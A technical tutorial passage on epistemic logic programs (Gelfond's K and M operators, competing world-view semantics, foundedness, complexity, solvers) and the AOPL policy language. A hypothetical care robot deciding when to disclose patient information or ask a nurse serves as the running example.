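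K can also apply to a compound statement, where its position affects the meaning. In Gelfond's example, a department's database records that Sam or John teaches the Pascal course. "It is known that somebody teaches Pascal" is true, because each answer set contains a teacher. "There is somebody who is known to teach Pascal" is false, because the teacher differs between the sets. Similarly, if a care robot's program records only that the patient has appointed either the daughter or the son to make decisions, it establishes that there is someone to call but not which of them it is.

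To use K and M inside rules, we need to know which collection of answer sets they refer to. The difficulty is that a rule with K may change the very answer sets that K surveys. Gelfond handled this in the same way as default negation, by guessing the outcome and checking it. The definition in his 1991 paper contained what Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, call an egregious error. As far as Gelfond could recall, it crept in at the last moment, when he was trying to meet the conference's time and space limits. The 1994 version works as follows:

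1. Guess a collection W of sets of literals.
2. Delete every rule that has a K or M condition that is false in W. Then strike the K and M conditions from the rules that are left. The result is the reduct, which contains neither operator.
3. Find all the answer sets of the reduct.
4. Compare them with W. If the two collections are identical, W is a world view.

Conditions such as `not K p` count as K conditions in step 2. The reduct may still contain default negation, which the ordinary answer-set test removes in step 3. *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain* therefore describes the procedure as a twofold reduct.

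If a program contains neither K nor M, step 2 changes nothing, and the only world view is the collection of all its answer sets. Other programs may have no world view or several. The program `p :- not K p.` has none. The rules `p :- not M q.` and `q :- not M p.` have two world views, {{p}} and {{q}}, each containing one answer set. With `not` in place of `not M`, the same rules have one world view containing both answer sets. When there are several world views, Gelfond's answer to a query is yes only if the statement holds in all of them.

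### Computing the robot's world view

The new version of the rule for asking is

`ask_human :- not K permitted(disclose), not K -permitted(disclose).`

We leave the other three rules of the two-forms program as they are and try three guesses.

Suppose first that W consists of the two old answer sets, {consents, permitted(disclose)} and {refuses, -permitted(disclose)}. Since `permitted(disclose)` and `-permitted(disclose)` each appear in only one set, `K permitted(disclose)` and `K -permitted(disclose)` are both false. This makes `not K permitted(disclose)` and `not K -permitted(disclose)` true, so step 2 removes both conditions and `ask_human` becomes a fact. The reduct's answer sets both contain `ask_human`, but the sets in W don't, so the guess fails.

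Now we add the missing literal to the guess:

- {consents, permitted(disclose), ask_human}
- {refuses, -permitted(disclose), ask_human}

Each of the two verdicts still occurs in exactly one set, so step 2 produces the same reduct as before. The reduct's answer sets are exactly the two sets in the guess, so the guess is a world view.

As a third guess, suppose W contains only {consents, permitted(disclose)}, as if the robot were sure of the consent. `K permitted(disclose)` is then true, and step 2 deletes the rule for asking. But the fact `consents or refuses.` is still in the reduct and gives two answer sets where W has one, so the guess fails, and the robot cannot know that the patient consented just by assuming it.

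The program has no other world view. Step 2 either turns `ask_human` into a fact, which leads to the world view we have found, or deletes the rule. If it deletes the rule, the reduct's answer sets are the two old ones, in which neither verdict is known, so step 2 should have kept the rule and the guess fails. The answer to `permitted(disclose)` is therefore unknown, and the answer to `ask_human` is yes.

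The new rule gives the same results as the old one on the simpler records. If the record shows consent, `K permitted(disclose)` is true and the robot discloses without asking. If the record is blank, the only world view is {{ask_human}}.

Gelfond's repair of the scholarship program is the same:

`interview(X) :- not K eligible(X), not K -eligible(X).`

*eclingo* (2020), a paper about a solver of that name, reports that this program also has a single world view. Its answer sets are {fair(mike), interview(mike)} and {high(mike), eligible(mike), interview(mike)}, so the committee interviews Mike whatever his grades are.

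Fandinno and colleagues describe this as reasoning in layers. The first layer derives what it can about eligibility, the second uses the resulting answer sets to add the interview, and a third could contain a rule such as `appointment(X) :- K interview(X).` The robot's program has the same structure, since the verdict does not depend on `ask_human`. If a K condition depends on its own conclusion, as in `p :- K p.`, the 1994 definition also accepts a world view in which the belief in p supports itself. Later authors have proposed rival definitions to prevent this.

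The form of the rule does not determine what should follow from an unknown verdict. *Solving Epistemic Logic Programs using Generate-and-Test with Propagation* (Fandinno and Lillo, 2024) gives an example in which a person is a suspect if the program establishes neither that she broke a rule nor that she did not. These conditions match those for `ask_human`, but here a person about whom the program has no information becomes a suspect, which is a much more serious result than a question to a nurse.

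K and M can also restrict what a system does while the facts remain unknown. Fandinno and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who wants to shoot a turkey and doesn't know whether the gun is loaded. Firing unloads the gun, and loading it is impossible if it is loaded already. Two integrity constraints describe an acceptable plan:

```
:- not K -alive.
:- M impossible.
```

The turkey must be dead at the end in every answer set, and no answer set may contain an impossible action. The plan "load, fire" kills the turkey in every case but breaks the second constraint, because the gun may already be loaded at the start, which would make loading it impossible. The plan "fire, load, fire" satisfies both constraints. A care robot could use a constraint of the second kind to rule out any plan that would harm the patient in even one answer set.

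### The closed-world assumption with M

The closed-world rule `-p(X) :- not p(X).` also applies within one answer set at a time. Gelfond proposed to replace it with

`-p(X) :- not M p(X).`

With this rule, p counts as false only if no answer set contains it. Fandinno and colleagues compare the two versions in a program with three objects, a, b and c, and the single fact `p(a) or p(b).`

| Query | Rule with `not p(X)` | Rule with `not M p(X)` |
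|---|---|---|
| p(c) | No | No |
| p(a) | Unknown | Unknown |
| -p(a) or -p(b) | Yes | Unknown |

Under the first rule, the answer sets are {p(a), -p(b), -p(c)} and {p(b), -p(a), -p(c)}. The rule makes the missing alternative false in each set, which turns "at least one of the two" into "exactly one". Under the second rule, the program has a world view with the answer sets {p(a), -p(c)} and {p(b), -p(c)}. `M p(a)` and `M p(b)` are both true, so the rule makes p false only for c and leaves open whether p holds for both a and b.

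Gelfond gave another example of why this can be risky. A suspect is extremely dangerous if he is both violent and a psychopath, and is not if he lacks either property. The police know that Sam is violent or a psychopath, and may not have ruled out that he is both. If we apply the first closed-world rule to both properties, one answer set makes Sam violent and not a psychopath, and the other makes him a psychopath and not violent. Both contain `-dangerous(sam)`, so the program entails that Sam is not extremely dangerous, which Gelfond called overly optimistic. With the M version, the answer is unknown.

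The M version can give a program additional world views. For `p(a) or p(b)`, there are two more, one whose only answer set is {p(a), -p(b), -p(c)} and one whose only answer set is {p(b), -p(a), -p(c)}. If we guess that p(b) is in no answer set, the rule derives `-p(b)`, which excludes the answer set that would have contained p(b) and so makes the guess true. This causes no problem in the table, since a yes must hold in every world view.

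It does cause trouble for the care robot. Suppose we add two lines to the two-forms program, which already has the K version of the rule for asking:

```
asked.
-consents :- asked, not M consents.
```

The program still has a world view in which both answer sets contain `ask_human`. But it now has a second one, whose only answer set is {asked, refuses, -consents, -permitted(disclose)}, and there the prohibition is known, so the robot has no reason to ask. Since `ask_human` no longer holds in every world view, the answer to it changes from yes to unknown. Shen and Eiter's definition, which prefers world views that contain less knowledge, would discard the second one. Under the 1994 definition, the older rule `-consents :- asked, not consents.` is the better choice here because it leaves the program with one world view, in which the robot asks. The older rule treats the alternatives as exclusive,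 but this does no harm because the patient signed only one form.

### When an ordinary solver is enough

If a program has exactly one answer set, K and M are unnecessary, because being in every answer set and being in some answer set both mean being in that one. Gelfond proved that the two closed-world rules also give the same answers for an ordinary program with a single stable model.

A programmer can often tell from the rules that a program has at most one answer set. This is guaranteed if no rule offers alternatives in its head and no atom depends on its own default negation, either directly or through other rules. The care robot's original program meets both conditions. But the facts about each patient come from the hospital's records, and a single entry of the form `consents or refuses.` violates the first condition. Anyone who relies on the simpler rule therefore has to restrict what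 staff can enter as well as what programmers can write.

If a program may have several answer sets, software outside the program can check them. *Cautious reasoning in ASP via minimal models and unsatisfiable cores* (2018) distinguishes cautious reasoning, which returns the atoms in all answer sets, from brave reasoning, which returns those in at least one. These correspond to K and M respectively. For the care robot, we could leave out the `ask_human` rule, request the cautious consequences, and have the software call a nurse if neither verdict is among them.

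The same check is possible with a solver that only reports whether a program has an answer set. Fandinno and colleagues add a constraint against the statement in question and run the solver again. The robot needs three runs:

1. Run the program unchanged, to make sure that it has an answer set at all.
2. Add `:- permitted(disclose).` and run it again. If no answer set remains, the permission was in all of them.
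3. Replace the constraint with `:- -permitted(disclose).` and run it once more. If no answer set remains, the prohibition was in all of them.

If one of two forms has been signed, the second run leaves only the answer set with the refusal, and the third leaves only the one with the consent. Neither verdict is known, so the robot should ask.

The drawback is that the result arrives only after the solver has finished, so no rule in the same run can use it. Faber and Woltran, in *A Framework for Programming with Module Consequences*, show that adding ordinary rules to the program does not solve this. Adapted to the robot, their example looks like this:

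```
settled :- permitted(disclose).
settled :- -permitted(disclose).
```

Both answer sets of the two-forms program contain `settled`, so `settled` is a cautious consequence of the program, although neither verdict is. A proposed remedy puts the first program into a module that passes its cautious or brave consequences to other programs as facts.

A single run of an ordinary solver can also do this. Faber and Woltran, in *Manifold Answer-Set Programs for Meta-Reasoning*, make a separate copy of the program for every atom they want to check. To find the cautious consequences, they add a penalty whenever an atom is true in its own copy, so it stays true there only if the original program has no answer set without it. The drawback is that the combinations of answer sets multiply quickly. An example with three atoms and two answer sets produces eight combinations, plus one answer set that signals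 inconsistency.

The outside check is probably sufficient for the care robot, because calling a nurse is the last step. If further rules depend on that call, such as what to tell the daughter in the meantime, a second program can take `ask_human` as a fact. This fails if the outcome of the check affects the rules that produce the verdict, because the first run would then need the result of the second. The outside check also moves the policy on asking a human from the program into the surrounding software, where an ethics committee that reads only the rules would not find it.

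Solvers for K and M automate much the same procedure. Fandinno and Lillo's solver uses one ordinary program to guess which K conditions are true. It then computes the cautious consequences of a second program under that guess, and accepts the guess only if those consequences agree with it.

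## Which world views count, and what it costs to compute them

Under Gelfond's 1994 definition, as noted, the rule `p :- K p.` lets the belief in p support itself. If p means that an act is permitted, the rule becomes

`permitted :- K permitted.`

The one-rule program `permitted :- K permitted.` makes an act permitted if the act is known to be permitted. It gives no information about any act, but it has two world views. If we guess {{}}, the condition `K permitted` is false, so the reduct is empty and its only answer set is {}, which matches the guess. If we guess {{permitted}}, the condition is true. Removing it leaves the fact `permitted.`, whose only answer set is {permitted}, which also matches the guess.

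The second world view surprised Gelfond. According to Fandinno and colleagues, Teodor Przymusinski first noticed such unsupported beliefs, and Gelfond spent a few years trying to remove them before giving up. He tried again in 2011, and several other groups followed with their own definitions.

An answer of yes must hold in every world view, so the answer to `permitted` is still unknown. But a robot that relies on the first world view its solver finds could act on a permission nobody gave.

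### Two cases that cite each other

Programmers are unlikely to write this rule, as Fandinno and colleagues admit, but sensible rules can combine to the same effect. Their example is a property that spreads along the edges of a graph. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee lets permission carry over from one case to another by precedent:

```
permitted(Y) :- K permitted(X), precedent(X,Y).
permitted(a).
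precedent(a,b).
precedent(c,d).
precedent(d,c).
```

The K in the first rule lets a case serve as a precedent only if its own permission holds in every answer set. The committee permitted case a, which is a precedent for b, so b is permitted too. Cases c and d have only each other as precedents.

The 1994 definition accepts one world view in which only a and b are permitted, and another in which all four cases are. In the second, the permissions for c and d depend on each other, and nothing in the facts leads to either. The ordinary answer-set test would exclude this loop if the rules did not use K. The 1994 definition accepts it because it checks each K condition against the guessed world view and then deletes the condition, which removes the mutual dependence from the reduct.

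The loop also interferes with escalation. If the robot asks a person about every case whose status is not known, it asks about c and d in the first world view but not in the second, so the answer to "should it ask about c?" changes from yes to unknown.

### Repairing the definition

Gelfond's 2011 definition changes the reduct. If `K p` is true in the guess and not negated, it becomes the ordinary condition `p` instead of disappearing. The one-rule program then reduces to `permitted :- permitted.`, from which nothing follows, so the guess {{permitted}} fails. The loop between c and d fails in the same way.

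A slightly larger program defeats this repair. Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro (2020), in *Autoepistemic Answer Set Programming*, give one that we can adapt to the two cases. Suppose an old minute records that the committee permitted c or d, but not which:

```
permitted(c) or permitted(d).
permitted(d) :- K permitted(c).
permitted(c) :- K permitted(d).
```

The sensible world view has two answer sets, {permitted(c)} and {permitted(d)}, and neither permission is known. The 2011 definition also accepts a world view whose only answer set contains both permissions. Its reduct replaces conditions on all answer sets with conditions on a single answer set, which gives the rules `permitted(d) :- permitted(c).` and `permitted(c) :- permitted(d).` Whichever case the minute permits, the other then follows.

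In 2015 Kahl, Gelfond and three co-authors extended the replacement to K conditions under default negation. This makes no difference to the two cases, but it does affect M, since `M p` is short for `not K not p`. Consider the rule

`permitted :- M permitted.`

The rule `permitted ← M permitted` permits an act if the permission may be believed. The 1994 and 2011 definitions give this rule two world views, {{}} and {{permitted}}, while the 2015 definition keeps only {{permitted}}. Kahl and his co-authors argued that a rational agent should find `M p` easier to accept than p, since `M p` only requires p to be true in one answer set.

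In *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, Shen and Eiter (2025) defend the same result with the example of a secretary who assumes that every member of a research group will attend the weekly meeting unless they say they will be absent. This is a good assumption about meetings, but as a rule about permission it would permit every act on which the program has no information, which is weak permission again.

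Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and Su, also in 2015, replaced the reduct with a comparison between a candidate and smaller versions of it. A candidate fails if we can remove atoms from its answer sets and still satisfy every rule, with default negation evaluated on the original sets. For {{permitted}} and the rule `permitted :- K permitted.`, removing the atom makes the condition false, so the rule still holds and the candidate fails. Among the remaining candidates, they prefer those that leave more undecided.

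Shen and Eiter adopted a similar preference in the 2016 journal version of their paper on epistemic negation. Their definition starts from the world views of Kahl and his co-authors and discards one if another makes all the same `not K` conditions true and at least one more. Both definitions reject the world view in which c and d are permitted together, because the alternative leaves both permissions unknown.

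A preference of this kind helps only while the better alternative exists. Cabalar and colleagues showed this by adding a constraint, which for our two cases is

`:- not K permitted(c).`

The constraint eliminates the sensible world view and leaves the one in which the two cases support each other. This one counts as a world view under all the definitions so far.

### Foundedness

Cabalar and colleagues objected that researchers had been testing their repairs on the same examples without defining self-support. They proposed a definition, foundedness, adapted from a similar one for ordinary answer-set programs.

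To test a world view, we pick one or more groups of suspect atoms, each from one of its answer sets (the same answer set may supply several groups). A rule justifies a suspect atom if the atom is in its head and the rule meets four conditions:

1. Its body is true in that answer set.
2. None of its ordinary positive conditions is in the same group.
3. Its head contains no other true atom from outside the group.
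4. None of its positive K conditions is about an atom in any of the groups.

The world view is unfounded if we can choose the groups so that no rule justifies any suspect. The first three conditions come from the older definition, and the fourth deals with K.

In the disputed world view, we take `permitted(c)` as one group and `permitted(d)` as another. The minute does not justify `permitted(c)` because its other alternative, `permitted(d)`, is also true, and the precedent rule does not because its K condition is about a suspect. The same holds for `permitted(d)`, so the world view is unfounded.

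Cabalar and colleagues then built a semantics by combining equilibrium logic with Robert Moore's logic of an agent that reflects on its own beliefs. They proved that its world views are exactly the founded world views of the 1994 definition. With the constraint added, the program about c and d has no founded world views.

Foundedness may not catch every unsupported belief. Fandinno and colleagues give a program that is troublesome under all these definitions. In the care robot's terms, it is

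```
consents or refuses.
consents :- K consents.
permitted(disclose) :- K consents.
:- not permitted(disclose).
```

Every definition returns the single world view {{consents, permitted(disclose)}}. The first line supports the possibility that the patient consented, but nothing in the program supports certainty that they did.

### What a constraint may do

*Subjective constraint monotonicity* means that adding a constraint made only of K and M conditions to a program can eliminate world views but never create one. The world views that remain are the original ones that satisfy the constraint.

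*Epistemic splitting* applies to programs with two layers, where the upper layer refers to the lower one only through K and M. A definition of world views satisfies splitting if we can always compute the world views of the lower layer first, use each of them to evaluate the K and M conditions in the upper layer, and then combine the results. *Splitting Epistemic Logic Programs* (2018) proposed this as a minimal requirement. A constraint made of K conditions is an upper layer, so any definition that satisfies splitting also satisfies constraint monotonicity. The converse is false, because *Founded (Auto)Epistemic Equilibrium Logic Satisfies Epistemic Splitting* (2019) showed that Gelfond's 2011 definition satisfies constraint monotonicity but not splitting.

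A program of two lines is enough to make the definitions disagree about what the robot knows:

```
consents or refuses.
:- not K consents.
```

The patient signed one of the two forms, and a programmer has added the requirement that consent be known.

| Definition | Constraint monotonicity | Splitting | Foundedness | Is consent known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelfond, 1994 | Yes | Yes | No | No world view |
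| Gelfond, 2011 | Yes | No | No | No world view |
| Kahl and others, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fariñas del Cerro and others, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shen and Eiter, 2016 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cabalar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No world view |

The "yes" comes from the guess {{consents}}. Kahl and his co-authors replace `K consents` with `consents`, which turns the constraint into `:- not consents.` This excludes the answer set with the refusal and leaves exactly the guess, so the guess succeeds. Under the 1994 definition, the guess satisfies the constraint, so the constraint drops out of the reduct. The first line then gives two answer sets instead of one, so the guess fails.

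The "yes" is alarming for a robot that handles permissions. A hospital might add the constraint as a safety check, to keep the robot from acting on uncertain consent. Under three of the definitions, adding it would make the robot conclude that the patient had consented. Under the other three, the program would have no world view, which the surrounding software can detect and report.

### Are these conditions too strong?

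Shen and Eiter think that neither foundedness nor constraint monotonicity should be mandatory. *Constraint Monotonicity, Epistemic Splitting and Foundedness Can in General Be Too Strong* (2020) first raised the objection, and their 2025 paper develops it into a rival set of principles. One of its examples, with the letters replaced by atoms for the care robot, is

```
full or partial.
partial :- full.
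permitted(disclose) :- full.
:- not K permitted(disclose).
```

The patient signed either a full consent or a partial one, such as one for discussing medicines only. A full consent includes the partial one and also permits the robot to disclose the diagnosis. The last line requires this permission to be known.

Shen and Eiter start from the first rule, which offers a choice between `full` and `partial`. If we choose `full`, then `partial` and the permission follow, and the constraint holds. If we choose `partial`, nothing else follows, and the constraint fails. They conclude that the program should have one world view, {{full, partial, permitted(disclose)}}.

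Constraint monotonicity rules this out, because it means that adding a constraint can only eliminate world views. Without the constraint in the last line, the only answer set is {partial}, because it satisfies the first three rules and is smaller than the set with all three atoms. Adding the constraint cannot bring the larger set back. The larger set is also unfounded, since the only rule for `full` has another true atom in its head.

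Their alternative keeps Gelfond's principle that we should believe nothing we are not forced to believe, but interprets it differently. After selecting one option from each "or", we must be able to derive every atom in a set in some order without circularity. Among the sets that pass this test, we keep the smallest, and among collections of such sets, we keep those that make as many `not K` conditions true as possible. The set {partial, permitted(disclose)} satisfies the rules and is smaller than the expected one, but it fails the first test because nothing in it lets us derive the permission.

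Shen and Eiter also give a practical example in which a holding company wants to sell some of its companies without losing any products. In one instance with three companies, the correct solution is to keep the first two, but the standard answer-set test does not find it. They argue that nobody can prove that a semantics returns the intended solutions for every program, so we have to judge its principles by cases like these.

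Part of the case for the stricter conditions is that constraints can serve as tests. Fandinno and colleagues describe an attacker who can take over a machine through its file-transfer service or its remote-login service. The program guesses which services to close, and the constraint `:- M root.` rejects any choice that leaves the attacker a way in, even in one answer set. The only choice that passes is to close both services. Constraint monotonicity guarantees that the surviving world view was already a world view before the constraint was added, so the constraint did not create the beliefs that satisfy it.

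The two sides seem to read "or" differently. For the holding, "or" means that a decision is still open, and a constraint describes what the decision must achieve, so it makes sense to choose whichever alternative satisfies it. On the care robot's ward, "or" means that nobody knows which form the patient signed, and the hospital's wish for a known permission is no evidence about which one it was. The stricter conditions therefore look right for programs that represent what is known about a patient, even if Shen and Eiter are right about search problems.

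### The cost of checking

K and M make programs harder to solve under any of these definitions. Complexity theorists measure this difficulty with the polynomial hierarchy. At its first level, NP, a computer can guess a solution and check it quickly. At the second level, Σ₂ᴾ, checking the guess is about as hard as solving an NP problem, and each further level adds another such step. For problems in NEXP, guessing and checking may take exponential time.

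| Program | Does an ordinary program have an answer set? | Does a program with K and M have a world view? |
|---|---|---|
| No variables, no "or" | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| No variables | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ |
| Variables | NEXP with an NP oracle | NEXP with a Σ₂ᴾ oracle |

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any problem of the given class in one step. In each row, K and M raise the complexity by one level. The extra level comes from guessing which K conditions hold, because we can check the guess only by examining all the answer sets of the reduct.

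The entry for programs with variables and K comes from *Epistemic Logic Programs* (Eiter, Fichte and colleagues, 2025), which used Shen and Eiter's 2016 definition. The precedent rule has two variables, X and Y, which a solver replaces with every combination of cases. A thousand cases could produce a million copies of the rule, and the number grows faster still for rules with more variables. Eiter and colleagues also showed that the problem drops to the fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy if there is a fixed limit on how many arguments a predicate can take, as there typically is in practice (`precedent` takes two). Shen and Eiter's new semantics reaches the fifth level even without variables, which they count as an advantage because it can express more problems.

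These are worst cases. The care robot's program has two K conditions, so a solver needs to consider at most four combinations of truth values. But a program for a hundred patients with two conditions each has 2²⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any solver to test one by one.

### Working solvers

Fandinno and Lillo reduce the number of combinations by propagation. Their new version of the solver eclingo derives the consequences of each guess while still guessing. If it guesses that a K condition is false, and some rule then makes an atom true in every answer set, that atom must be known. The solver drops any such guess that treats the atom as not known, without testing it. They give a family of programs with *n* independent choices for which the older method generates 2ⁿ candidates, while propagation excludes in advance all but the one that is a world view.

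The solver comparison used 326 problems, with a ten-minute limit on each. The scholarship problems are versions of Gelfond's program with more students. The Yale problems are about the turkey and the gun, and the bomb problems ask for a plan to defuse a bomb hidden in one of several packages.

| Solver | Scholarship (145) | Yale (7) | Bomb (174) | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New eclingo | 145 | 7 | 131 | 283 |
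| Earlier eclingo | 124 | 7 | 17 | 148 |
| EP-ASP | 28 | 7 | 45 | 80 |
| selp | 60 | 5 | 8 | 73 |
| elp2qasp | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |

EP-ASP also has a planning mode, in which it solved 86 of the bomb problems. The last two solvers translate the whole program into another language instead of guessing and testing. The scholarship column matters most for escalation, because the interview rule has the same form as `ask_human`. The new eclingo solved all of the scholarship problems, in 18 seconds on average.

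Solvers follow different definitions of a world view. eclingo implements Gelfond's original semantics, so it accepts the world view in which cases c and d permit each other. EP-ASP follows the line of Kahl and his co-authors. Given the two-line program with the constraint on consent, eclingo should report that there is no world view, while EP-ASP should report that the patient consented. A hospital that switched solvers could therefore change its robot's behavior even if it kept the same rules.

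Simple translations let a solver for the 1994 definition also handle the 2011 and 2015 reducts. To find founded world views, the software has to compute the 1994 world views and then check each for foundedness.

### The plain escalation rule

Fandinno and colleagues describe a class of programs that don't need this extra check. They call a program epistemically tight if we can number its atoms so that the head of a rule always has a higher number than any atom in its positive K conditions. Atoms that occur together in a rule outside K must share a number. For these programs, the 1994 and the founded definitions give the same world views. The precedents c and d can't be numbered this way, because each would need a higher number than the other.

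The rule for `ask_human` passes because both of its K conditions are negated. Gelfond's 2011 definition agrees with the 1994 one on such programs too. The remaining definitions give the two-forms program the same world view as before, with `ask_human` in both answer sets. As long as the verdicts come from ordinary rules and do not depend on `ask_human`, the choice of definition does not affect when the robot asks.

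The agreement can end once K or M helps to produce a verdict. For instance, the closed-world rule with M gave the two-forms program a second world view in which the robot did not ask. Foundedness does not remove that world view, because the program is epistemically tight. The two-line program showed that constraints on what the robot must know are just as risky.

The hospital can keep precedents if their citations never form a loop. It could ensure this by accepting only precedents older than the cases they support, which would give every case a place in the numbering. Every permission would then trace back to a committee decision or an entry in a patient's record.

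## Norm languages: permitted, forbidden, unstated and disputed actions

The care robot's disclosure policy needs two rules. A hospital's full policy would need many more, with exceptions and duties as well as permissions. In 2008 Gelfond and Lobo designed a language for such policies, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL). A policy writer states what an agent may and must do in AOPL rules, which a fixed translation turns into an answer-set program.

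AOPL programs use both negations but neither K nor M. The definitions that later authors built on these programs still refer to all of a program's answer sets, and small differences in wording determine how the definitions classify an act on which two norms disagree.

### Rules and preferences in AOPL

An AOPL policy comes with a separate description of the agent's environment, which lists the possible actions and the fluents. A fluent is a property that actions can change, such as whether somebody has authorised a mission. Every state of the environment makes each fluent either true or false. For an action e, the policy can then contain statements like these:

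```
permitted(e) if cond
-permitted(e) if cond
d1: normally permitted(e) if cond1
d2: normally -permitted(e) if cond2
prefer(d1, d2)
```

The first two rules are strict. The rules with "normally" are defaults, or defeasible rules, and they have labels so that other statements can refer to them. The last line gives d1 priority over d2 whenever the condition of d1 holds. A strict rule overrides any defeasible rule that conflicts with it. Obligations take the same forms, with `obl(e)` for a duty to do e and `obl(-e)` for a duty not to do it. A rule for `-obl(e)` releases the agent from a duty to do e.

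A strict rule translates directly into an ordinary rule with the same head and conditions. The defeasible rule d1 becomes

`permitted(e) :- cond1, not ab(d1), not -permitted(e).`

Here `ab(d1)` (for "abnormal") means the case is an exception to d1. The last condition blocks the rule if the program derives the opposite verdict. The preference becomes `ab(d2) :- cond1.`, so d2 doesn't apply in any case that meets the condition of d1.

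### The officer who authorised a mission

Gelfond and Lobo's main example is about military command. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, takes it up to show how a policy can go wrong. It starts with two sentences:

1. A military officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorised.
2. A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorised.

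Both sentences sound strict. If we translate them that way, a colonel who has authorised a mission is both permitted and forbidden to command it, and the program has no answer set. Gelfond and Lobo therefore made both rules defeasible and gave the colonel's rule priority. For such a colonel, the program is

```
authorised.
colonel.
-permitted(command) :- authorised, not ab(d1), not permitted(command).
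permitted(command) :- colonel, not ab(d2), not -permitted(command).
ab(d1) :- colonel.
```

The last line comes from the preference and makes `ab(d1)` true, which blocks the prohibition. Nothing blocks the permission, so the only answer set contains `permitted(command)`. Without the last line, each verdict blocks the rule for the other, and the program has two answer sets, one with the permission and one with the prohibition.

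| Who wants to command | Strict rules | Defeasible, no preference | Defeasible, colonel's rule preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain who authorised the mission | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Colonel who authorised the mission | No answer set | Permitted in one answer set, forbidden in the other | Permitted |
| Captain who did not authorise it | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The policy contains no permission for the captain in the last row to take command, although most readers would assume one because the prohibition is aimed at people who authorised the mission themselves.

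Inclezan objects to how Gelfond and Lobo repaired the example, because the person who encodes a policy may know less about the army than the person who wrote it, and could easily guess wrong about which rule is the exception. That approach also doesn't scale to long policies. Inclezan would rather have the software find the conflict and show the two sentences to the policy's author.

### Compliance in every answer set

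A program entails a literal if the literal is in all its answer sets. Gelfond and Lobo used entailment to classify actions, and we can restate their definitions with K:

| Class | Definition | With K |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly compliant | The program entails `permitted(e)` | `K permitted(e)` |
| Weakly compliant | The program does not entail `-permitted(e)` | `not K -permitted(e)` |
| Non-compliant | The program entails `-permitted(e)` | `K -permitted(e)` |

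Inclezan proved that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant, because its permission is in every answer set and no answer set can contain both a permission and a prohibition for the same action. Weak compliance therefore covers both the colonel, who has an explicit permission, and the captain, to whom no policy rule applies. An agent that prefers explicitly permitted actions needs a narrower class for the captain's case.

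Meyer and Inclezan (2021) had already changed the definition in *APIA*, apparently for this reason. In their version, an action is weakly compliant if the policy is unclear about whether it is permitted, so explicitly permitted actions no longer count. They describe this as an adaptation of the 2008 definition, but a reader who knows only the class's name could easily confuse the two definitions.

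The original definitions also leave a gap when an agent does several things at once, because each class requires all the parts to have the same property. Suppose the care robot hands the daughter the medicines, which is permitted, while disclosing the diagnosis, which is forbidden. The combination is neither weakly compliant, since one part is forbidden, nor non-compliant, since the other is permitted. Meyer and Inclezan close this gap by classifying anything that fits no other class as non-compliant.

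### Underspecified and ambiguous actions

Inclezan distinguishes two ways a policy can fail to give a verdict. An action is *underspecified* in a state if no answer set contains `permitted(e)` or `-permitted(e)`. It is *ambiguous* if some answer sets contain the permission and all the others contain the prohibition. The case of the captain who did not authorise the mission is underspecified, and the colonel's is ambiguous if the policy lacks a preference.

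To test for underspecification, we add two constraints to the program:

```
:- permitted(e).
:- -permitted(e).
```

If an answer set remains, the action is underspecified. An action is ambiguous if it fails this test and the program entails neither verdict.

The test needs only one answer set without a verdict, while the definition requires all of them to lack one. Inclezan makes the two agree by not allowing permissions or obligations in the conditions of rules. Suppose we ignore this restriction and let the robot leave a written note about the diagnosis if it may disclose the diagnosis:

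`permitted(leave_note) :- permitted(disclose).`

If disclosure is ambiguous, one answer set permits both acts, and the other forbids disclosure and contains no verdict on the note. The second answer set satisfies both constraints, so the test classifies the note as underspecified, although the first answer set permits it. By definition, however, the note is neither underspecified nor ambiguous. Mike's eligibility for a scholarship had the same pattern, true in one answer set and undetermined in the other. The restriction also excludes rules of precedent, because they derive one permission from another.

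AOPL does not represent another source of ignorance, ignorance about the state itself, because each state assigns a truth value to every fluent. If a patient has signed one of two forms and nobody knows which, the robot is in one of two possible states. The policy gives a definite verdict in each, so Inclezan's tests would find nothing wrong with it. Inclezan mentions incomplete information about the state as future work.

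If we write `consents or refuses.` into the program anyway, K and M have the same values for the disclosure as for an ambiguous action. The robot therefore can't tell from these values alone whether it lacks a fact or has two conflicting norms. Searching the filing cabinet could resolve the problem only if a fact is missing.

### Explaining why there is no verdict

A program needs access to the policy rules to explain a missing verdict. Inclezan's translation turns each policy rule into facts that record its label, head, conditions and original English sentence. General rules then derive which policy rules apply. Verdicts take the form `holds(permitted(e))` and `holds(-permitted(e))`, which the solver treats as two unrelated atoms, so both can occur in the same answer set. A contradiction between two strict rules therefore no longer eliminates every answer set, and the program can report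 which rules caused it.

If an action is underspecified because the policy has no rule about it, the program tells the author so. If there are rules but none applies, the program lists each one with its English text and the conditions that do not hold. On a blank record, the care robot's program would report that the rule for permission fails because `consents` does not hold, and the rule for prohibition fails because `refuses` does not hold. A nurse could then see what to ask the patient. If the action were opening the curtains, the program would report that there are no rules about curtains, and the question would go to whoever writes the policy.

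Because states are complete, the explanation is the same whether the patient never gave consent or staff never recorded it. The policy's author would need another fluent, such as `asked`, to distinguish the two cases.

For an ambiguous action, the program searches for two defeasible rules that give opposite verdicts, where the conditions of both rules hold and no exception blocks either. In the colonel's case, it finds the two sentences about authorised missions. The same check could separate disputed norms from missing facts. If we translated the two-forms program in the same way, with both rules defeasible, each answer set would satisfy the conditions of only one rule, so the program would find no pair.

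Inclezan also checks permissions against obligations, which Gelfond and Lobo had not done. Suppose a captain has authorised a mission, and a further sentence in the policy requires officers to command a mission if their superior orders it. If the superior does so, the answer set contains both `obl(command)` and `-permitted(command)`, and the captain breaks a rule either way. The solver does not object, because nothing connects the two predicates. Inclezan ranks such clashes by urgency:

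1. The policy requires a forbidden act.
2. The policy permits an act and also requires the agent not to do it.
3. The policy requires an underspecified act.

### Is a disputed act weakly compliant?

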